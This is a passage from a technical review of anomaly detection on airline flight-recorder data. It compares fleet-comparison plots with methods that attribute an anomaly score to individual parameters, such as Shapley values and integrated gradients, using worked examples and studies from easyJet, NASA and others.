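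Their argument against a recording error is sound, and it depends on seeing several traces together. But they considered only two explanations. If the crew or the autothrottle had varied the thrust, fuel flow, engine speed and acceleration would also have moved together, on both engines at once. A plot of the throttle position, like the one used for FL_22, might help distinguish a commanded change from a fault.

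The plots for FL_21 were mostly inconclusive. Compared with the baseline, during the last part of the descent both engines were turning more slowly, the rudder was further to one side, and the aircraft was descending faster. The rudder position was probably due to a crosswind. Maille and Statler suggested that the aircraft had descended at idle power, slowed down, and then needed more power and a lower nose to avoid a stall. They called this speculation because they had no plot of airspeed during the descent and landing.

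The software had used airspeed to score the flight, but the reproduced plots left it out because it was not among the main contributors to the score. The parameters that make a flight unusual are not always the ones a pilot needs to understand it. Because the flight was divided into phases, the plots also stopped at the end of the low-speed descent, about five seconds before touchdown, and missed the part of the landing that might have shown whether the crew had a problem.

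This work did not test whether the plots help analysts. Maille and Statler interpreted the plots themselves, with support from an easyJet captain, Airbus specialists and people who had worked on NASA's software. They did not have safety analysts review the same flights with and without the comparison, time anyone's review, or check their interpretations with the crews. NASA had developed one of the tools, and Airbus, which partly funded the French side of the work, had helped develop the other. The study gives good reason to think that informed people can find interesting things in such plots, but it does not show how often an ordinary analyst would reach the right decision.

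### Which flights count as comparable

The quality of a comparison depends on the flights in the background. For example, the Morning Report missed seven fast approaches at easyJet. It had only the aircraft's speed, as did Oehling and Barry's model, whereas AirFASE measured the difference between that speed and the aircraft's reference approach speed, which depends on its mass.

Suppose a heavy aircraft should approach at 140 knots and a light one at 125. A light aircraft flying at 140 is 15 knots too fast, but its trace runs through the middle of the heavy aircraft's traces and looks ordinary. Maille and Statler noticed that their baseline covered a very broad range of approach speeds, and thought differences in mass might explain it. Their plot could have falsely reassured a reviewer.

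The other problem is that hazards can be common. Of the 289 easyJet flights, 172 had at least a low-severity event for a high rate of descent between 2,000 and 1,000 feet. When more than half of the flights have the same fault, a flight with it looks normal. The high-severity case in the analysed group received an atypicality score of zero for that phase.

Updating the baseline can make this harder to notice. An airline would normally compare each flight with its most recent peers, so if crews gradually start to descend faster, the baseline shifts too. Maille and Statler accept that a flight can be atypical against one baseline and typical against another. They see some use in such mismatches, because a flight that breaks the exceedance rules but looks normal among its peers may point to a systemic problem. The airline can only find these flights if it keeps running the exceedance rules alongside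 the comparison.

Overlap with severe exceedances was also low in a larger study. In *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, Das, Li and colleagues analysed 25,519 landings by one type of aircraft at a European airport, 729 of which had at least one exceedance of the highest severity. A clustering method that flagged the 277 most unusual flights included only 39 of those 729. When the researchers set it to flag a tenth of all flights, it included 220.

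### Better parameters and narrower groups

Defenders of comparison plots can reply that these faults come from how the plots are set up. Maille and Statler propose a derived parameter (one calculated from other parameters) to account for the reference speed. If the plot showed how many knots each flight was above or below the reference speed for its landing, heavy and light aircraft could be compared against the same normal flights, and a fast approach would stand out.

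This is a good solution for speed, but a model given both speeds may not find the difference between them. The study by Das and colleagues included both target and actual airspeed among its parameters. *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that reports the same comparison, describes a landing with exceedances for high approach speed that both machine-learning methods missed. The airspeed trace looked normal overall, and the aircraft exceeded its target speed only slightly and briefly.

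However, someone has to know in advance that mass affects approach speed and that the difference is worth calculating before it can become a derived parameter. Exceedance rules depend on the same foresight. Adding derived parameters therefore gives an airline better comparisons for the hazards it already understands.

The other remedy is a narrower comparison group, such as flights of similar mass in similar wind, but this leaves few flights in each group. Dividing the easyJet researchers' 210 baseline flights into three ranges of mass and two kinds of wind would give an average of 35 flights per group. The most extreme 5 per cent of 35 flights is fewer than two, so one odd landing could move the edge of the "normal" range. Collecting more flights takes months, and by then the season or the procedure may have changed. The study already compared flights from its last two months with a baseline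 from the previous four, so a change in the weather could have made some of the later flights look atypical.

Narrowing the comparison group won't reveal a fault that most crews share. To spot one, the reviewer needs a standard from outside the data. One easy improvement would be to plot the airline's own limit alongside the peer flights, so that the reviewer can see when a typical flight falls outside the procedure.

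### Percentile bands and a map of abnormal moments

Li's thesis developed these displays further. Early in the work, each flight came with 51 plots, and an expert needed at least 30 minutes on average to review it. Li noted that conventional plots made this harder because they showed only the flight under review, so analysts had to recall the normal range or look it up.

In Li's version, a red line shows the flagged flight and blue bands show the others. The dark band covers the middle half of the flights at each point (25th to 75th percentile), and the lighter band covers the middle 90 per cent (5th to 95th). Li preferred percentiles to standard deviations because percentiles do not assume a bell-shaped distribution and a few extreme values barely move them. Bands would be useless for settings with only a few possible values, such as autopilot on or off, so for these the plot shows the share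 of flights with each value at each distance from touchdown.

The bands are easy to misread in two ways. The lighter band is drawn to exclude a tenth of all flights at each point, so across 51 plots even an ordinary flight would be outside it on about five at any moment. Leaving the band is therefore weak evidence on its own that a flight is unusual. A flight can also be unusual while staying inside every band, because each plot shows only one parameter. For example, an airspeed that is normal with the flaps down may be too low with a flap setting normally used at higher speeds, and the reviewer has to compare the two plots to notice this.

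Li added a coloured map so that analysts don't have to search through all the plots. Each row is a parameter, and each column is a distance from touchdown. A statistical model estimates how probable each value was at that point by adding up several weighted bell curves fitted to past flights. The more probable half of values are green, the least probable 5 per cent are red, and the rest are shades in between. Clicking a red block opens the plot for that parameter. The map is close to attribution, but here it is mainly an index to the plots.

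Four airline pilots tried the displays. All had experience with flight data programmes, and together they had flown more than 48,600 hours. Each reviewed the same 16 approaches, which Li had chosen from 88 flagged flights to represent different patterns. The pilots sometimes saw the full percentile bands and sometimes only the median flight, with or without the coloured map. After each review, they rated how easy it had been and how satisfied they were with the time it took.

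With the map, fewer responses expressed dissatisfaction with how easy the task was or how long it took. Replacing the bands with a single median line made no obvious difference to these ratings, and some pilots preferred the simpler plot. Li ran no statistical tests on the ratings because there were so few. The ratings measure only satisfaction, and Li had no independent record of which flights were hazardous, so he could not establish whether any display led to better judgements.

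### Whether the expert can do the rest

The pilots' judgments are more direct evidence on whether a plot is enough. On one approach, the map highlighted the roll angle and vertical speed, and the traces showed a high, fast aircraft descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute when it was 3,000 feet above the runway. One pilot suggested that the crew had turned from side to side to lengthen the path and lose height. All four pilots rated the approach as a safety hazard. On another approach, the model had found an unusual pattern of thrust, but the pilots all considered the flight normal, and one praised it as a good technique for saving fuel and reducing noise.

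The four pilots disagreed on many other flights. Li measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On whether a flight was a hazard, alpha was 0.38 for flights that both of Li's algorithms had flagged, 0.20 for flights that only one had flagged, and 0.10 for flights that only the other had flagged. These values are low for experienced reviewers looking at the same recordings. However, Li stresses that each pilot saw a given flight in a different version of the display, so the display may have caused some of the disagreement.

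The pilots' comments suggest that much of the disagreement had other causes. They split two against two on one approach. The pilots who called it abnormal noted that the aircraft was slightly high, with its engines at idle until about two miles out, and was not stable at 1,000 feet. The others had also seen the abnormal rate of descent, but one pointed out that it had returned to a stable value by about 700 feet. The pilots had read the same trace but applied different standards. On a different approach, one pilot wrote that it would count as unstabilised if the crew had been flying in cloud, which the display did not show. More detailed bands would not have resolved either case, because the reviewers needed the airline's criterion and the weather.

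### Comparing a flight with a family of flights

A percentile band combines all past flights into one range, even if they fall into several distinct groups. Cluster displays keep the groups apart. In the easyJet study, FL_20 belonged to a cluster of five landings that included all three flights for which AirFASE had recorded questionable braking. Seeing that a flight closely resembles four others, some of them already labeled, gives a reviewer a much better starting point than an anomaly score does.

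Nichanian, Koch and Li (2025) built such groups for a known local hazard in *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection based on flight data*. (This is Wen-Chin Li of Cranfield University, not the author of the MIT thesis.) At Tenerife South, a nearby volcano affects the wind, and the headwind can increase by up to 40 knots over the last three miles before runway 07. The aircraft then gains lift and energy when the crew want it to be stable. The researchers calculated the change in headwind at every 25 feet of the final 1,000 feet for 1,332 Airbus A320 approaches.

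They sorted these profiles with a self-organising map, a simple neural network arranged as a four-by-four grid. Each cell starts with its own profile. The method takes one flight at a time, finds the cell with the closest profile, and adjusts the profiles of that cell and its neighbours to be slightly more like the flight's. After many repetitions, each of the 16 cells holds a typical pattern, and similar patterns are near each other. The researchers plotted the flights in each cell, with their average as a red line.

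Most cells contained steady, falling or slowly rising headwinds, but three contained a rise of at least 15 knots within about 250 feet. By this count, wind shifts affected 88 flights, while the airline's exceedance-based analysis had found 27. Nichanian and colleagues see the extra flights as a chance to study how crews coped with the wind without exceeding any limit.

The method avoids one weakness of bands, because even a frequent pattern can have its own cell. A reviewer could see that the flight met a sharp wind shift and that many others at Tenerife had too. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They chose the airport for its wind, clustered the flights on headwind alone and decided which cells mattered. The 88 flights they counted met certain wind conditions, but that does not mean the airline should have investigated them all.

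### Fleet comparisons in commercial tools

Comparison displays moved into commercial products early. Chidester reports that by 2004 NASA had licensed the Morning Report to at least one vendor, and that vendors had adopted some form of the project's earlier tools.

A newer kind of product shows the comparison to the pilots who flew the flight. The best-known example is FlightPulse, an app that GE's aviation business developed with Qantas. GE says it lets pilots compare data from their own flights with anonymised figures for their colleagues, and promotes it for saving fuel as well as for safety. These are a vendor's claims, and even an app that pilots like using might not change how they judge an unusual approach.

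Pilots shown a comparison for their own flight may remember some of the context missing from the plot, such as the controller's instructions and the wind. An analyst looking at the same plot would have to go through the gatekeeper to get it.

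## Attributing the anomaly score to parameters and moments

Plots of past flights show how a flagged flight differed from its peers, but not which of those differences the model used. Attribution divides the model's anomaly score among parameters and moments in the flight. Its supporters think a flag is incomplete without it.

### The case for showing what drove the score

Reviewers don't have time to read every trace. The landings in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* had 132 parameters each, and Li's experts needed at least half an hour for 51 plots. If an attribution assigns 90 per cent of the score to the recorded track during two seconds of the approach, the reviewer opens that trace first, sees a value of zero and dismisses the flag within a minute.

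Two flights can also have nearly the same score for unrelated reasons. *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning*, by the NASA researchers Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler, shows two landing approaches from 2023 that their software flagged in American radar tracks. A small jet at Philadelphia made a short turn onto its final approach and scored 340.7. An Airbus A321 at Denver, which may not have been lined up with its runway, scored 344.1. A reviewer would ask different questions about each flight, but couldn't tell that from the scores.

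Plots of single parameters hardly help when only the combination of values is rare. A reviewer who checks such a flight one parameter at a time will find nothing unusual, and won't know whether the model was wrong or they missed something. An attribution gives the reviewer a short list of traces to read together. The reviewer may also see a good reason to set the flag aside, for example if most of the score came from a sensor that engineers know is faulty on that aircraft.

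Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, divide the work between software and expert. The software identifies the inputs that made the model treat a case as anomalous. These inputs are like a list of symptoms, which the expert combines with knowledge of the system to reach a diagnosis. An attribution therefore has to be faithful to the model's calculation and short enough to use, but it does not have to explain the flight.

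### Three ways to divide a score

Many recent systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the recording from them. After training on mostly normal flights, it rebuilds normal flights well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. Memarzadeh and colleagues square the difference between each recorded value x and its rebuilt value x̂, and flag a flight when its error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations.

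A total of squared errors is easy to divide into shares:

share of parameter i = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

If the software keeps the errors for each second separate, the analyst also gets a map of parameters against time. The calculation takes almost no computing time, and the errors add up exactly to the anomaly score. But it shows where the rebuilt recording was wrong, not necessarily which input caused the error.

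Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The parameters are the players, and each subset S of parameters has a worth v(S), roughly the score the flight would get if the model knew only those parameters. With n parameters, the Shapley value of parameter i is:

φᵢ = Σ over subsets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

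The Shapley value of parameter i is the average increase in the anomaly score when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parameters one at a time. The values for all parameters add up to the full score minus the score when no parameters are known. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the family of software usually used to calculate them.

The number of subsets doubles with each parameter, so the sixty measurements in Oehling and Barry's model would produce more than a billion billion. Exact calculation is possible for short lists, as in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026), a finance study that goes through every subset to divide an autoencoder's error. For longer lists, software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets. The software also needs a way to represent "not knowing"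 a parameter, because a model built for sixty numbers will not run on forty. The usual solution is to fill the gaps with values from other flights.

Integrated gradients need a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, so they do not suit decision trees. The method starts from a normal flight x′, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the flagged flight x. Along the way it tracks how steeply the score F changes with each parameter:

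IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to the difference between the two flights' scores. A parameter with the same value in both flights gets an attribution of zero, however unusual that value is.

### A worked example with two engine readings

Suppose a model monitors one engine's fuel flow and fan speed at a fixed point on the approach, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Across past flights, their correlation is 0.9. On the flagged flight, fuel flow is +2 and fan speed is −1.

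Neither value is extreme. If the readings follow bell-shaped curves, about one flight in 22 has a fuel flow that far from average, and about one in three has such a fan speed. But high fuel flow nearly always goes with high fan speed, and on this flight it doesn't. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for the correlation ρ, takes this into account:

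D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²) = (4 + 3.6 + 1) ÷ 0.19 = 45.3

Without the correlation, the result would be 4 + 1 = 5, which about one flight in twelve would reach. Only about one in seven billion would reach 45.3.

The simplest way to divide the score between the two readings is to square each one separately, which gives 4 and 1, or an 80/20 split. An analyst given this split will look at the fuel-flow trace, see an unremarkable value two standard deviations above average, and probably dismiss the flag. But the split accounts for only 5 of the 45.3 points, and the other 40.3 come from the conflict between the readings.

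For Shapley values, let the worth of each subset be its own squared distance: 4 for fuel flow alone, 1 for fan speed alone, 45.26 for both and 0 for neither. With two parameters there are only two orders to average:

fuel flow: ½ × 4 + ½ × (45.26 − 1) = 24.1

fan speed: ½ × 1 + ½ × (45.26 − 4) = 21.1

Each reading gets its own square plus half of the 40.3 from the conflict, which gives a 53/47 split. This is much more useful to the analyst than the 80/20 split, because it shows that both readings matter and should be plotted together.

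Even so, the Shapley values can't distinguish one broken relationship from two extreme values. Two unrelated readings at 4.9 and 4.6 standard deviations would produce the same 24.1 and 21.1. Showing the 40.3 as a separate item would distinguish the two cases. The values also can't identify the fault, which could be the fuel-flow sensor reading high, the fan-speed sensor reading low, or the engine actually burning too much fuel.

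Integrated gradients, with the average flight as the baseline, split the score into 30.5 and 14.7. The simplest possible autoencoder compresses the two readings into one number, in effect their average of 0.5, and reconstructs both as 0.5. Each reconstruction is off by 1.5, so the error is split equally between the two readings.

| Method | Fuel flow | Fan speed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate squares | 4.0 | 1.0 | 80/20 |
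| Shapley values, using each subset's own distance | 24.1 | 21.1 | 53/47 |
| Integrated gradients from the average flight | 30.5 | 14.7 | 67/33 |
| Error shares of a one-number autoencoder | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50/50 |

All of these are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. An analyst who sees only a bar chart labelled "contribution" cannot tell which one it shows.

### Finding the moment before a known event

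Sometimes an airline knows what went wrong on a flight and wants to know when the trouble began. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, built a model at NASA's Ames Research Center to look for precursors, earlier moments that tend to go with the event.

Exceedance software labels whole flights, and nobody labels the moments within them. Multiple-instance learning can train a model despite these coarse labels. It treats each flight as a bag of moments and assumes that a bag with the event contains at least one moment that indicates it, while a bag without the event contains none.

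1. A recurrent neural network reads the approach from about 25 nautical miles out to touchdown, in steps of a quarter of a mile. It carries a memory of what came before, so each step comes with the history of the flight so far.
2. At each of the roughly 100 steps, it produces a probability pₜ that the flight belongs with those that had the event.
3. The probability for the whole flight, ŷ, is the highest of these: ŷ = max(p₁, …, p_L).
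4. Training compares ŷ with the flight's label y, which is 1 for the event and 0 otherwise, and reduces the loss −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]. On a flight without the event, this pushes the probability down at every step. On a flight with it, at least one step has to rise.

The analyst can then read the probabilities along the approach and treat the steps above a chosen threshold as precursors.

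The data came from Airbus A319s and A320s that an unnamed airline flew in Europe in 2010 and 2011. About 500 flights had a high-speed exceedance, meaning that at around 1,000 feet their airspeed was above the target plus a tolerance. Janakiraman cut more than 300 parameters to about 60, then removed airspeed, groundspeed and others that would only have restated the event. On held-out test flights, the model scored 0.98 for area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Without its memory it scored 0.94, and an older multiple-instance method scored 0.80.

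Those numbers show that the model can tell the two groups of flights apart, but not that it marks the right moments, because there were no labelled moments to check against. The evidence that it does comes from a handful of flights that Janakiraman examined individually.

On one flight, everything was normal down to 2,000 feet. The probability rose at about 1,500 feet, five miles out, where crews usually set the flaps and this crew had not. On another flight, the flaps were also late, but the probability had already risen about ten miles out, where the speed reference was too high and the engines were turning fast. The speed reference came down about three miles later, but the aircraft was still fast when the flaps were due. An analyst who knew only about the late flaps might recommend a reminder to set them on time, whereas one who also knew about the earlier rise would ask who chose that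 speed and why.

False alarms can also be informative. One flagged flight had no exceedance but had the same early error in its speed setting, which was worth seeing even though the speed returned to normal in time. Another had late flaps but normal speed, and Janakiraman accepts that flag as the model's error.

The method assigns each probability to a moment, so someone still has to look at the traces around that moment to identify the parameters involved. The flight's probability is the highest among its time steps, so training requires the probability to rise at only one step, which need not be the earliest or the most useful. The model also needs many examples of an event that the airline can already define, so it would have no training examples for a flag that marks something new.

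### Explaining a class by its neighbours

A semi-supervised model, which learns from a small number of labelled flights and many unlabelled ones, can explain a flag by giving its type. Memarzadeh and colleagues describe one from 2022. Its training balances classifying the labelled flights correctly, rebuilding all the recordings accurately, and grouping similar flights compactly inside the model.

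That last goal provides the explanation. The model represents each flight internally as 256 numbers, or a point in 256-dimensional space. If a new flight falls in a group whose labelled flights were mostly speed anomalies, the reviewer has a reason to suspect a speed problem and earlier cases to compare the flight with.

The training data were 18,313 recordings of flights on approach, each 160 seconds long with 19 variables. About two-thirds were nominal, 22.9 per cent had speed anomalies, 7.2 per cent path anomalies and 3.2 per cent control anomalies. The researchers kept another 6,105 for testing. They drew the arrangement as a two-dimensional map and coloured each flight by its true class. They also compared the groups with the classifier's uncertainty, and propose using that to choose which flights experts should label next.

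This model would give a reviewer a category and some precedents, but it wouldn't identify the parameters or moments behind the flag. The map can also mislead, because reducing 256 dimensions to two distorts distances, so points that look close on the map may not be close in the model. A new type of hazard would have no labelled neighbours.

Labels can improve the simpler autoencoder too. When Memarzadeh and colleagues trained one on nominal flights only, the share of its flags that were correct rose by 36.8 percentage points, and the share of anomalies it caught rose by 27.3 points. This probably matters for error shares as well, because an autoencoder trained on many late-flap approaches learns to reconstruct late flaps, and the error shrinks where the analyst needs to see it.

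### Contribution and cause in recent recorder studies

Studies of flight recordings from 2025 and 2026 still build on these ideas. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) applies a reconstruction model to ten recorded parameters from the final approach, and trains it without the anomaly labels in the data. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026) divides the task for light aircraft between two networks. The first uses the whole flight to determine whether anything is wrong, and the second searches short stretches of data for the fault. Each stage has its own explanation, so analysts can at least distinguish an unusual kind of flight from an unusual engine reading.

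*Automated Anomaly Detection and Causal Analysis for Civil Aviation Using QAR Data* (2025) goes further and uses attribution to assign causes. The study trains a model built from decision trees on approach data from 487 flights by one aircraft type, to recognise events such as a high rate of descent or a deviation from the glide slope. It then uses SHAP to rank how much each parameter contributes to predicting an event. It explicitly treats this as the parameter's contribution to causing the event, and uses the rankings to decide whether the cause was human or environmental.

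Their own example shows the problem. When they examined a high rate of descent between 2,000 and 1,000 feet, the top parameters were vertical speed and radio altitude, which define the event, and they removed both. The next three were the flight path angle and the fan speed and fuel flow of engine one. The flight path angle also restates the event, because it is little more than the rate of descent compared with the speed over the ground. They class all three as human factors and provisionally conclude that human factors caused the event.

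The scheme has no category for technical faults. It classifies both pilot inputs and the state of the aircraft as human factors, so it attributes a low fan speed to the crew whether they closed the throttle, the autothrottle closed it, or the engine failed to respond. In *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection*, odd readings from one engine led experts to recommend an inspection. This scheme could have classified the same readings as human factors.

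On another flight, the 2025 scheme attributes a glide-slope deviation to human factors because the localizer deviation, the difference between actual and target speed, and the rudder position ranked highest. A gust of wind could have changed all three. If an airline passed this attribution to the gatekeeper, the crew might have to answer for a deviation caused by the weather.

Janakiraman reports a stronger result more cautiously, claiming only a correlation. One nautical mile before the 1,000-foot check, about 85 per cent of nominal flights had their final flaps set, compared with only 12 per cent of flights with the high-speed event. Setting the flaps late could cause the high speed, since flaps slow the aircraft. But high speed can also delay the flaps, because crews may not extend them above a certain speed. Janakiraman notes that this may have happened on the flight with the early speed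 error.

One alternative is to start with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. *Causal-Copilot* (2025), a general tool for data analysis, offers SHAP rankings but handles outliers separately, by tracing unusual values back through such a graph. This should suit aircraft quite well, because engineers already know that the throttle drives the fan, the fan produces thrust and thrust changes the aircraft's speed. If the fan speed is odd and the throttle position is normal for the situation, the engine is suspect. But a graph of recorded parameters cannot include the controller's instruction or the crew's intentions, which often determine what an analyst should do.

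### How blame moves between correlated sensors

An attribution can point to the wrong sensor, even as a statement about the model. In the earlier example of two engine readings, suppose that the fuel flow really was +2 and the fan was turning at the matching speed of about +1.8, but a broken sensor reported −1. The anomaly score should then be attributed entirely to fan speed, but the simple autoencoder attributes half of it to the fuel-flow sensor, which is working correctly.

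This happens because an autoencoder rebuilds each value from all of its inputs. A bad reading distorts the rebuilt values of the parameters that normally move with it, so the healthy readings look wrong by comparison. The faulty sensor is easier to identify when more sensors move together. For example, if four sensors always move together and one fails, an autoencoder that rebuilds each as their average will put 75 per cent of the squared error on the failed one and about 8 per cent on each of the others. The fault is hardest to locate when only two parameters are related.

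Shapley values can also split the attribution for one problem among several related parameters. An engine problem that shows up in six parameters may appear as six modest contributions, all ranked below a single odd rudder reading. If two parameters carry almost the same information, decision trees may use either one, and retraining on slightly different flights can reverse their ranking. An analyst who sees "left engine speed" top the list in March and "left fuel flow" in April might think the problem has changed.

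### Which normal flight to start from

An attribution also depends on which flight is treated as normal. In the engine example, integrated gradients started from the average flight. If they start instead from an ordinary past flight with the flagged flight's high fuel flow (+2) and the fan speed that usually goes with it (+1.8), fan speed gets the whole difference in score, 41.3, because fuel flow is the same in both flights. If they start from an ordinary flight with the flagged flight's fan speed (−1) and a matching fuel flow (−0.9), fuel flow gets the whole difference, 44.3.

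Sipple and Youssef propose a rule for choosing the baseline. They take the past observations that the model scores as most normal, cluster them so that every way of operating the system has an example, and use the example closest to the anomaly. They also prove that two baselines very close to each other, at the same distance from the anomaly and with the same score, give almost the same attribution. Small sampling differences should therefore matter little, but the choice between two different kinds of normal flight can still change the result. In their own illustration, equally distant baselines attribute the anomaly to different parameters. In the engine example, the two ordinary flights are 2.8 and 2.9 units away from the flagged one, so a trivial difference in distance could decide which sensor the analyst is told to examine.

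SHAP has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The 53/47 split came from measuring each subset by itself. If the software instead replaces a missing reading with the average, the Shapley values for the same flight become 30.5 and 14.7, a 67/33 split. Two tools both labeled "SHAP" could disagree for this reason alone.

Outside aviation, *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) identifies the stability of SHAP explanations as a remaining gap, particularly with autoencoders. It proposes taking the baseline from data that match the anomaly's context. For a landing, this would mean the same aircraft type and runway, and preferably a similar mass and wind. This is sensible, but it is limited by the same shortage of flights that limits narrow comparison plots. The display should at least name the baseline, for instance "compared with 400 A320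 landings on this runway since January", because the percentages mean very little without it.

### How far explanation methods agree

Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Exathlon*, ran three explanation methods on the same anomalies. Their data come from a computing cluster but are similar in kind to flight data, with 2,283 measurements every second, some of them correlated. They ran ten data-processing programs over two and a half months and deliberately disturbed some runs, for example by cutting off the input. This produced 97 labelled anomalies of six types. For the explanation tests, they reduced the measurements to 19 features.

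Of the three methods, LIME explains the model by making small changes to the input, recording how the score changes, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The other two, MacroBase and EXstream, look for what distinguishes the anomalous period from the normal period just before it, without using the model.

The researchers drew five samples from one anomaly, in which the input had stalled, and used each method to explain each sample. EXstream gave the same single feature every time. MacroBase gave the same eight features every time and added a ninth once. LIME gave five different lists of three to five features, and no feature appeared on all of them.

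The disagreement between EXstream and MacroBase is fairly harmless. When input stops, the number of records received, the number processed and the processor time are all relevant, and Jacob and colleagues think a method that keeps one of them and a method that keeps all three may both be right. The variation in LIME's answers is more worrying, because the event had not changed.

The table gives averages over all six types. The consistency figure is roughly the number of different features that appeared across repeated explanations divided by the number in a typical explanation, so 1 means every explanation listed the same features.

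| Method | Features per explanation | Consistency within one anomaly | Consistency across anomalies of one type | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroBase | 3.2 | 1.39 | 2.80 | 2 |
| EXstream | 2.9 | 1.42 | 3.72 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 4.0 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 245 |

The figures for anomalies of the same type matter most to an analyst who tracks trends. All three methods tended to give different features for such anomalies, so counting how often a parameter ranks first would be a poor way to find recurring problems.

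The study did not test SHAP or integrated gradients. Its labels record what kind of disturbance occurred and when, but not which features a correct explanation should contain, so a method could give consistent explanations that are wrong.

### Ways to check and repair an attribution

The easiest way to answer some of these objections is to group parameters. If the software treats fuel flow and fan speed as a single player called "engine one", the group gets the whole 45.3, and nobody has to decide whether to split it 53/47 or 67/33. The analyst opens both traces, which is the right action under either split. Software can group moments in the same way, by treating each stretch of time as one unit. However, someone who knows the aircraft has to choose the groups, and some parameters in different groups will still be correlated, since engine power affects speed and speed affects when the flaps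 can move.

Another option is to use a model that needs less explaining. Garcia, Stephens and Napoli (2024) argue for simple detection models whose inputs an expert can interpret directly. This removes much of the doubt about what the model computed. But the designers have to choose the right inputs in advance, so detection again depends partly on their foresight, as it does with exceedance rules.

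Deletion tests check whether an attribution is faithful. The tester replaces the top-ranked parameter with a normal value, runs the model again and sees how far the score falls. If it hardly moves, the parameter did not matter much. (The changed flight is also close to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to be different for the flight not to be flagged.)

In the engine example, replacing fuel flow with its average cuts the score from 45.3 to 5.3, while replacing fan speed with its average cuts it only to 21.1, so fuel flow seems to matter more. But the second replacement creates a flight with high fuel flow and average fan speed, which is very rare, so part of the remaining score comes from the test itself. If the tester instead replaces each reading with the value that normally goes with the other, the score falls to 1 when fuel flow changes and to 4 when fan speed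 changes. Both parameters easily pass the test, which confirms that the score depends on the pair but can't show which sensor failed.

To test whether an explanation identifies the faulty parameter, researchers need faults whose location they know. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) takes this approach with signals from a nuclear reactor. It compares a sensor's SHAP contributions in data where its readings were false with those in data where they were sound. It also uses rules written by hand to identify the faulty sensors, such as one that compares the recorded rate of change with a separately calculated one. An airline could run a similar test by adding a constant offset to the altitude on a few hundred ordinary flights and counting how often altitude ranked first in the explanation. This would take little effort, and an airline could reasonably ask a vendor for the result before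 buying.

Planted faults are tidier than real ones, but records of real faults are becoming available. *Pneuma* (2026) contains 71,451 flight records from Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s, with maintenance records of documented faults in the bleed air system, which takes hot compressed air from the engines for use elsewhere in the aircraft. The symptoms include small shifts, slow responses and inconsistencies between sensors, and vary with the phase of flight. An attribution method would have to handle conflicts much like the one between fuel flow and fan speed.

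Sipple and Youssef have already measured attributions against one real aircraft fault. The fuel pump of a small aircraft partly failed in flight, and the fuel pressure rose to between 80 and 120 pounds per square inch, when it normally stayed between 50 and 80. Technicians marked which of 16 recorded parameters were relevant, and the researchers divided one unit of blame, β, equally among those. The attribution error is the average gap between β and the blame B that a method assigns, over D parameters:

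error = Σ |Bᵢ − βᵢ| ÷ D

Across 448 anomalous observations, the average error was 6.0 per cent for integrated gradients, 7.4 per cent for SHAP and 12.8 per cent for LIME. On a faulty ventilation unit in an office building, the figures were 7.5, 13.1 and 13.8 per cent. Sipple and Youssef claim a significant advantage for integrated gradients in both cases, but they highlight only the ventilation unit in their table of results.

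These percentages make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the formula divides by the number of parameters. On the aircraft data, an explanation that assigned no blame to any parameter would have an error of one sixteenth, or 6.25 per cent, so integrated gradients, at 6.0 per cent, is only slightly better. If a method assigns exactly one unit of blame in total, an error of 6.0 per cent means that it misplaced about 48 per cent of that blame, and SHAP's 7.4 per cent means that it misplaced about 59 per cent.

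The fault was also easy to detect because the fuel pressure left its normal range. An ordinary exceedance rule could have caught it and shown which parameter was abnormal. Attribution is more useful when every reading looks normal by itself, and the fuel-pump test does not cover that case.

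## Explaining a flag in operational terms: expert reasons, rules and text

Even when an attribution identifies the right parameters, the reviewer may still have to work out what happened. Suppose a flight's anomaly score comes mostly from its distance to another aircraft, 2.5 miles horizontally and 600 feet vertically. This was routine if the two aircraft were landing on parallel runways, but if they were heading for the same runway, they had probably lost separation, meaning that they were closer together than air traffic control allows. Supporters of operational explanations think a flag should come with the expert's statement, "lost separation".

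### The case for an expert's statement

If a flag comes with only a list of parameters, every reviewer has to translate them into events for every flight, and two reviewers may reach different results. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that charts of feature importance also take considerable domain knowledge to turn into an operational explanation. The list "late gear, late flaps" would also have fitted both the risky Cincinnati approach and the safely managed one from Birmingham.

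A pilot can also dispute a statement about the flight. A pilot who reads on the display that an aircraft overshot the final approach can look at the track and disagree, but only someone who can rerun the model can dispute that lateral position contributed 41 per cent of the score.

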